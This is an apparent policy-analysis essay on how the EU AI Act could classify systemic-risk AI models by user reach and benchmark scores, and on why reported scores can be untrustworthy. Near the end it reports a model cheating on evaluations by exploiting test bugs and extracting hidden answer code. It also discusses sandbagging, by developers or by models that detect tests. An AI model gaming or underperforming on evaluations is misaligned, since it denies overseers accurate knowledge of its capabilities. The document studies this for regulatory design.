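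*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy et al., 2025) proposes reach as a better measure. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, and does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model by sending it inputs to which it responds. This includes someone who asks a chatbot a question but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Without this restriction, almost every internet user would be within the reach of every major model.

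Their proposal uses three counts for each model, taken over a fixed period such as a month:

- registered users of a website or app who send the model more than a set number of requests;
- unique IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that do the same on services without registration;
- users who make more than a set number of requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

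Every organisation that offers a model to many people would report these figures, whether it developed the model or only hosts it. The enforcement authority would add up the reported figures and compare the total with a threshold. Röttger and colleagues do not specify numbers but expect the relevant scale to be millions of users.

The API count has to be combined with the other two counts because one API customer may serve a very large audience. Suppose a developer's own chat site has 1.2 million monthly users in the EU, and the developer also sells API access to 300 companies. One of them runs a homework app with 2 million users, whom the developer cannot see. Under the proposal, the app's operator would report those users, bringing the total to about 3.2 million. Some pupils would use both services and be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make a negligible difference.

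To limit paperwork, only organisations with many users across all their models would have to report. The study bases the requirement on user numbers because a company with few employees and little revenue can still have a huge number of users.

All these figures depend on the companies' own records. Röttger and colleagues considered public substitutes such as downloads, internet searches and news coverage, but rejected them because they measure popularity and cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. They also rejected surveys because few people know which version of which model they used, even if they know they used ChatGPT. A company may announce a product's total number of users, but outsiders can rarely, if ever, work out the number for a single model.

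The study does not address whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand these reports. The operator of the homework app did not develop the model or put it on the market, so it is probably not the model's provider under the Act. The Commission might be able to obtain reports covering 1.2 million of the 3.2 million users from the developer, but have no clear right under the rules for model providers to ask for the rest.

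### Does reach belong in a law about frontier models?

Reach measures how many people a model can affect directly, not what the model can do. A three-year-old chatbot with 20 million users may be unable to help anyone build a weapon. A new model with dangerous hacking skills has no users on the day its training ends, when protection against theft may matter most. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach would burden more providers and could dilute the law's focus on frontier capabilities. The regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as technical safety.

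Röttger and colleagues reply that some harms grow with use and do not require an especially capable model. One of their examples is a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. A single conversation hardly matters, but millions could shift public opinion. Models might similarly reinforce gender stereotypes, spread American cultural norms at the expense of others, or mislead people about climate change. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think these smaller harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are.

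Those examples are hypothetical, and the confidence is based on how many people use these models rather than on measured effects on their beliefs. Still, it would be surprising if a consistent bias in a product used by tens of millions of people had no effect. The harder problem for the reply is whether the duties for systemic-risk models would help.

Röttger and colleagues checked this against the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet those duties. The four main risks in the draft all come from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does not reduce political bias, and the researchers regard red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as mainly relevant to dangerous capabilities. Most of the other duties are general enough to apply, since a provider could include tests for bias in its risk assessment. The provider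 of a weak but popular model would then have to do some useful testing, but also meet security duties that serve little purpose.

Reach therefore seems a poor reason by itself to put a model in this class, but it is more useful for deciding which models to examine first. If two small models come close to the leading models on dangerous tasks, and one has 500 times as many users, the Commission should probably start with that one, because more people could misuse it and any failure would affect more people. Recital 110, which the study quotes, supports this approach by describing systemic risk as increasing with both capabilities and reach.

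Evading the criterion by turning customers away would be costly for a provider, but it might instead divide them among several versions of a model. The study uses a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a model, so a company that released a new version every three months could keep restarting the count. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, which would help prevent this.

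A model's reach can also fall quickly. Röttger and colleagues suggest that regulators would need to reassess a model's status regularly, perhaps every month. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model had lost most of its users would have to wait at least six months to request a reassessment.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, rather than the AI Act. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the category covers search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a user's prompt. OpenAI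 has four months to comply, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports possible fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

The Commission designates services under the Digital Services Act and models under the AI Act. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with a much weaker one, the service would remain in its class as long as people kept using it. A far more dangerous model offered to fifty research laboratories would fall far short of the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users.

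Designating a service under the Digital Services Act is much simpler than designating a model under the AI Act because it relies on a count of users. Once the Commission knows the number, it mainly has to decide whether the service is a search engine or a platform. Under the AI Act, it has to weigh seven criteria, several of which depend on facts that the developer keeps secret. The Commission has designated 28 services and apparently no models. This is partly because the AI Act is newer, and the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began only in August 2026.

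The two laws also overlap in the harms they address. Very large services must assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors, public security and users' mental and physical well-being. These duties cover much of what Röttger and colleagues fear from widely used models, including the effect of political bias on voters. For ChatGPT, the duties weaken the case for also using the AI Act to address risks that come from wide use.

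User counts under the Digital Services Act help less when a model reaches people through many separate products. Suppose 200 apps use the same model and each has 300,000 monthly users in the EU. Even if a quarter of those 60 million users are duplicates, the model reaches 45 million people, which is the Act's threshold. No single app comes close to that number, and many of the apps may be neither search engines nor platforms. Only a count for the model itself, of the kind Röttger and colleagues propose, would show how many people a bias in that model could affect.

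## Benchmark scores as a legal trigger

A regulator can easily apply a user count by comparing it with a threshold. The AI Act's capability standard has no such number, but benchmark scores could provide one. If every developer ran the same tests in the same way, the law could cover every model that scored above a threshold, regardless of its training compute.

Hobbhahn and colleagues developed a rule of this kind in a study for the Joint Research Centre, published in October 2025. Because the study is external, it does not represent Commission policy, and they did not try to settle whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51. But they describe the method in enough detail for anyone to try it on real models.

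### Turning many scores into one

The rule relies on principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises a large table in a few numbers. Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the columns partly repeat each other. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a graph, and the points would form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud. A model's position on this line is a weighted sum of its two scores, and no other line preserves more of the differences between models. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. The same calculation works for any number of benchmarks.

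Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this method to 77 open-weight models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in a similar way. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Because the first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, they interpreted it as general capability.

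They also found that within each family, every tenfold increase in training compute raised this general score by about the same amount, though families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues call these relationships observational scaling laws, because they come from observing finished models instead of training new ones. The score is attractive to a regulator because it requires only test results, so the regulator can compare two closed models even if neither developer has published a compute figure.

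One objection is that the general score may mostly measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, repeated the analysis on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In a typical case, parameter count accounted for about 53% of the variation in the first component. If that holds generally, a benchmark trigger would partly measure what compute thresholds already measure. The remaining variation is still useful for a law because it includes the difference between an ordinary small model and one trained on excellent data. Kearns's proposed method for separating size from ability predicted scores on new tasks with smaller errors on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

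### The formula and its threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basket of six benchmarks. Two of them test agents on software and machine-learning projects. The other four, which they ran on 33 models to illustrate the method, are:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers to each;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour;
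- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The regulator collects the scores of many models, from weak to strong, in a table.
2. It standardises each column by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread, so that an easy benchmark and a hard one are on the same scale.
3. It calculates the first principal component, which gives a weight for each benchmark.
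4. It fixes the averages, spreads and weights, so that anyone can calculate the score of a new model.
5. It chooses a reference model and covers every model that scores at least as high.

With the four benchmarks, this produces the following formula:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The results enter as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. A total of zero corresponds to the average of the 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues' reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests. The formula gives it a total of 0.98, but they report 0.99, presumably because they calculated it before rounding the coefficients.

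A percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds more to the total than one on HumanEval because the 33 models' scores were closer together on GPQA-diamond. After this adjustment for spread, each of the four benchmarks contributes 23% to 26% of the weight. Because these weights are almost equal, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version that could average the four scores. It would lose little accuracy and be much easier to explain to a developer or a judge.

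Suppose a new model scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval. Its total is 1.95 + 1.77 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.63. That is above 0.99, so the rule covers the model.

The benchmark rule and the compute threshold would classify two models in the study's data differently. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B falls below the EU's compute threshold but scores 1.11, higher than GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold but scores only 0.52. With GPT-4o as the reference, the benchmark rule would cover Qwen2.5-72B and exempt Llama 3.1 405B. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders could check both results.

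The number of models the law covers depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

They also checked whether changes to the data would alter the ranking of the 33 models. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

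| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 percentage points in every score | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random errors of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 on average |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 on average |

The overall ranking is fairly stable, but a legal trigger depends on whether a particular model is above or below one line. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro would have lifted it to GPT-4o's level. If each of its four results had a random error of 2.5 points, its total would typically move by about 0.13, more than twice the gap. A regulator would therefore need a rule for models close to the line, and the proposal does not include one.

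Errors in running the tests can be far larger. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, third from the bottom, because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed this and describe their data as a proof of concept with known failures. For actual use, they recommend that the regulator specify exactly how to run each benchmark. On the four question-and-answer tests, for instance, the model would reason step by step without worked examples, and the developer would average three runs on each test except MMLU-Pro.

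### A cheap filter that is easier to evade

To spare weaker models the cost of the full basket, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages. Their percentages are only illustrative:

1. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the regulator assumes that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. If it scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH-level-5, testing also stops.
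3. Any remaining model takes the other tests, and the developer calculates its total.

Failing one of the two tests seems to be enough for a model to drop out at the second step. The wording of that step could mean that a model has to fail both, but the summary refers to poor performance on "individual benchmarks".

On that reading, the filter can exempt a model that the full formula would cover. If the example model scored 39% on GPQA-diamond instead of 54%, its total would still be about 1.14, well above GPT-4o's, but the second step would exempt it before anyone calculated that total. The table shows how far a single result would have to fall, with the others unchanged, for the model to be exempt by each route.

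| Benchmark | Example model's score | Escapes the filter below | Escapes the full formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 65% | about 50% |
| GPQA-diamond | 54% | 40% | about 34% |
| MATH-level-5 | 60% | 45% | about 32% |
| HumanEval | 90% | no filter | about 58% |

A developer could keep a model outside the law by deliberately lowering its MMLU-Pro score (sandbagging). The score would have to fall by just over 10 points for the model to fail the filter, compared with about 25 to bring the total below the threshold. An honest developer's model could also fail the filter if its abilities were uneven. This does not happen in the study's data, where all nine models at or above GPT-4o's level pass. But GPT-4o clears the MATH-level-5 cut-off by less than three points, so a model of equal overall ability could easily fail it.

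In response to the general worry about sandbagging, Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a low score on a well-known benchmark would damage a developer's reputation. That is probably true of a flagship model, but less so of one the developer sells to a few business customers.

Exempting a model only if it scored low on all three early tests would be safer. More models would then reach the third step, but the extra burden would be small. The study's own rule of thumb limits each benchmark to $1,000 in running costs and three days of work by one skilled person. Six benchmarks within those limits would require at most $6,000 and 18 working days, which is very little for a company that can train a near-frontier model.

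### What happens when models run out of questions to fail

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, usually 100%. They let the regulator lower the ceiling because some of the official answers may be wrong. If 4% are wrong, the best models may level off at 96%, and the benchmark would never count as saturated with a ceiling of 100%.

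The study's four benchmarks were already close to saturation when it appeared. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro might soon follow. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on all four benchmarks using the study's procedure. But much stronger models than o3-mini have come out since, so the four benchmarks probably no longer separate the leading models well.

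Saturation matters more the closer the legal threshold is to the most capable models. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4o, a saturated basket of benchmarks would still show that the newest models were above it. But the AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which puts the threshold near the top of the scale, where saturated benchmarks are worst at telling models apart. Three models that scored 96%, 97% and 98% on every benchmark would have totals of 4.49, 4.60 and 4.70, and a model with perfect scores would have 4.90, so a difference of 0.10 could come from one question in a hundred on each benchmark.

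Recalculating the weights from recent models could make this worse. The formula divides each score by the spread of scores on that benchmark, so if the spread shrank to a tenth, each percentage point would count about ten times as much. Small errors, such as a badly worded question, would then affect the totals more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The threshold should fall between the weakest model that counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest model that does not. Models that fell below a raised threshold could leave the class, which is difficult under the AI Act's current procedure.

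Frequent updates would also make it harder for developers to plan. A company that began designing a model in January could face different tests and a higher threshold when the model was ready in the autumn. Each new basket would also produce a new formula, so a score of 1.63 under the old formula could not be compared with scores under the new one. The regulator would have to run the reference model through the new tests, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

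### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models across long periods in which individual benchmarks saturate. It uses a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

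1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the results it has collected.

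Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so a regulator could retire a saturated benchmark without starting a new scale. The index has no maximum score. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the estimates use no information about time or compute.

A threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could have classified GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 sensibly. An earlier edition of the data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-4.5 a score of 136.5. A threshold of 145 would have covered GPT-5 and exempted GPT-4.5, whereas a training compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only GPT-4.5.

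In the same data, Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.7, GPT-4o between 128.4 and 129.1 depending on the version, and Llama 3.1 405B 128.1. They rank in the same order in the Joint Research Centre study. But their scores are so close that a legal threshold set at GPT-4o would treat nearly equal models differently.

The index would need some changes before it could serve as a legal measure. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. If the threshold were 150 and results for other models moved a model from 149.8 to 150.2, its developer would acquire new duties without having done anything. The regulator could prevent this by freezing an edition of the index for a period such as a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks fed into the index, so without a freeze the changes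 could be frequent.

A law would also have to specify how much reasoning a model may do during the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 136.3 in its basic setting and 140.2 with a large reasoning budget. Epoch reports a range of plausible values for most models, so the law would have to specify whether the middle or the lower end of the range must cross the threshold.

ECI coverage is weakest for the models that a benchmark trigger is most needed to catch. Epoch includes only models with at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%. In a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch acknowledged that it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". A small model trained on a stronger one's outputs might therefore have no ECI value when the regulator needed it. Some of the results come from developers' own reports, which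 may be selective, although Epoch also runs its own tests and collects independent results.

Since the code is public, a regulator could avoid these gaps by ordering the missing tests and calculating the index itself. That would also keep a legal classification from depending on a private organisation. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper on the method and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, although Epoch has full rights over the index. A company the law might cover would reasonably want any official version to be independent of its competitors.

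### ADeLe's fixed scales

The ADeLe Team, which published its method in *Nature* in 2026, objects that the results of both principal component analysis and the ECI depend too much on which models and benchmarks are included. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains little of the difference between them, so principal component analysis will not identify it. This is a serious problem for frontier regulation, because a dangerous new ability may exist in only one or two models when the regulator first needs to notice it.

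ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts instead from 18 capabilities that researchers define in advance. They include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. Each capability has a written scale for how much of it a question demands. One question might require advanced knowledge of natural science but little numerical reasoning. Once every question has a rating on each scale, researchers can see the level at which a model starts to fail for each capability, which gives a profile of 18 levels rather than a single total.

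A law could then set a threshold for one capability, or for a combination such as advanced scientific knowledge and advanced reasoning. The threshold would keep its meaning as new models arrived, because the written scales would not change. It would also depend less on benchmark names, which can be misleading. In an analysis of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team gave MMLU-Pro a validity of only 17%, based on how well the abilities it measures match those its designers said it measured.

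The team tested the profiles by predicting which questions 15 models would answer correctly on kinds of task left out of the analysis. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for unfamiliar tasks, but predicting whether a model could help someone carry out an attack is much harder than predicting whether it will answer a test question correctly. The most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the team has asked other researchers to help extend the method to newer models and agents.

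For now, ADeLe is better suited to investigating a model than to classifying it automatically. A law would have to specify which levels on which scales make a model dangerous, and nobody has established them. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using ADeLe for an earlier question under the AI Act, whether a model is general-purpose at all. ADeLe suits that question because it profiles many abilities, and the question is about how broad a model's abilities are.

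### Can a general score stand for danger in one field?

None of the four benchmarks in the formula directly tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A general score can indicate those abilities only if they rise along with the abilities the benchmarks measure.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One underlying ability may improve a model's performance on everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that improve together only because customers want them all and developers fund training for each. In the first case, a general score is a reasonable guide to danger in a field that nobody has tested. In the second, a developer could build a model with one exceptional skill and a mediocre general score.

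The evidence is mixed. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models, which suggests that abilities are closely linked. Epoch found that the first component explained about half the variation in its benchmark data. Models scored high on a smaller second component if they were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Epoch took this as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, the first component explained 69% of the variation, so their formula leaves out almost a third of it.

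Even a strong link across most models would not help identify a model deliberately built to be an exception. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model intensively on virology, and it scores 60%, 38%, 35% and 70% on the four benchmarks. Its total would be about −0.26, far below GPT-4o's, even if it matched the best models at virology.

Adding a virology test to the basket would not be enough to bring this specialist model above the threshold. Under the simple-average version, if it scored 95% on the new test and GPT-4o scored 50%, their averages over five tests would be about 60% and 61%. The model's weak results on the other tests would offset its high virology score. A separate threshold for virology would identify it.

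A law that relied on Epoch AI's published general index would have had no score for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although that version has a score on Epoch's cybersecurity index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch built the separate index from 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos Preview as a major advance in developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a weakness in software.

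Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, draws a similar conclusion. He co-wrote the benchmark formula with two others, but here he argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. He recommends classifying models by two triggers, general capability and the harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal.

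To limit costs, Vanschoren would also test in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take the basket of capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to detailed safety tests if they scored above a minimum on the benchmarks, had worrying results on the quick tests or were intended for high-risk uses. This arrangement could miss the virology specialist, which has a low general score and may show no sign of manipulation or loss of control. Unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use, it would not be given the biology test. Adding a short test for each serious danger to the first stage would fix this.

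The AI Act's capability standard calls for safety benchmarks that test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer system. Other safety benchmarks test whether it will, for example by counting how often it refuses dangerous requests. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but always refuses would pass a test of refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a provider cannot rely on such safeguards to keep a model out of the regulated class, so a legal trigger should measure what the model can do without them.

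A trigger based on refusals could also cover too many models. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a set of safety tests covering 12 kinds of hazard. A weak chatbot that gives offensive answers might do badly on these tests even if it couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe.

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests quite mature but says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Researchers are also developing tests of whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons. A separate legal threshold would therefore be easiest to justify now for cyberattacks. For loss of control, a regulator would do better to use test results as a reason to investigate a model than as an automatic trigger.

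## How far reported capability scores can be trusted

A legal threshold based on a test score, whether for general capability or for one field such as cyberattacks, is only as reliable as the score. A score can be wrong because the test questions leaked into the training data, the test is faulty, the tester used a weak or unusually strong set-up to bring out the model's ability (elicitation), or someone deliberately lowered the score (sandbagging). The law will cover too many models if scores are too high and too few if they are too low.

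### Leaked questions

When test problems leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score usually rises. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, is a well-documented case. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini could recall details of the description and the fix. The test did not require access to rivals' training data, so a regulator could run it too.

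A model may have seen the test questions in training even if it doesn't recite them. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking a model to predict the next token of a passage twice, once from the passage alone and once after showing it similar passages from the same collection. The extra text usually improves its predictions if the passage is new to it, but tends to worsen them if it has memorised the passage. On 11 open-weight models with known training data, the method scored 0.95 at separating seen collections from unseen ones, where guessing would score 0.5. However, the unseen texts were all newer than the training data, which may have made them easier to separate. A check takes at most 3,200 requests, but Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

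Leaks of benchmark questions into training data are even harder to detect in reasoning models. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), later reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) can conceal the evidence of an earlier leak. A regulator without training records can therefore sometimes prove a leak but can hardly ever rule one out.

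A regulator that has proof of a leak still does not know how many points to deduct. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaks raise scores, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, with every task included in the training data of only one version. Models scored about 25% on tasks they had not seen, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task, and rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain.

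If all four benchmarks in the formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues' study rose by that much, a model's total would rise by 0.33 to 1.08. The largest increase would put a model of average ability above GPT-4o. This comparison is only illustrative, because Singh fine-tuned two open-weight models on facts repeated 32 times, and real leaks could have larger or smaller effects. Some of the error would cancel out if the reference model had seen the same questions.

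### Faulty tests

A faulty test can raise or lower a score. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5%, was a test that rejected correct solutions unless they were written in a particular way. One such test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

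The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

Faulty benchmark problems are more misleading when information about their solutions has leaked into a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly request, and the model recalled it, apparently from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed.

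OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so lax that incomplete solutions pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks.

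This affects the benchmark trigger because Hobbhahn and colleagues include 50 SWE-bench Verified problems in their full basket. If those problems are typical of the benchmark, about eight are faulty. A cyber threshold would have similar problems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers 120 pairings of a cybersecurity benchmark with a possible fault, and the fault was present in 34 of them. One such fault is a prompt that leads the model to give a single letter when the correct answer requires several.

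A regulator can find many of these faults without knowing how the models were trained, because it needs only the test and a set of models' answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the questions flagged by a statistical check had a wrong or debatable official answer, compared with 3% of the rest. However, removing bad questions could move a model past the reference model, since *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it can change models' order on public leaderboards.

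### One model, several scores

Weak elicitation lowers a score, sometimes by a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* depend far more on the harness than on small differences in ability:

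| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another, so with a legal threshold of 80%, the choice of harness would decide whether the law covered it. A larger testing budget would not have closed the gap, since the lower-scoring run cost more (about $26,000, compared with about $19,000).

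ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the features designed for it. Regulators concerned with harm should give more weight to the second, because customers and attackers can use those features too. But they must then give the reference model the same advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

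Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that tests of agents do not have to bring out a model's best performance, because the rule depends only on relative differences. That works if a basic set-up lowers every model's score equally, which seems doubtful. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, although OpenAI had trained the model to retain it. Preserving the reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model that was not trained to rely on retained reasoning might lose less under the official harness.

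Elicitation can also be unusually strong. If a tester gives a model purpose-built tools, part of the score is due to the tools. A regulator can investigate the effect of elicitation without training details by trying better set-ups. A higher result proves that the first score was too low, but no result can rule out an even better set-up.

Cheating by the model makes the scoring itself uncertain. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

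| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

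Under the AI Act's relative standard, this choice could determine whether the model is regulated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way for experts to judge a model, but a company could easily challenge it in court if the law required a number.

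### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging lowers a score. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer might do it: making the model worse at the tests, or testing a capable model half-heartedly. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, but only if it could detect a test and respond differently.

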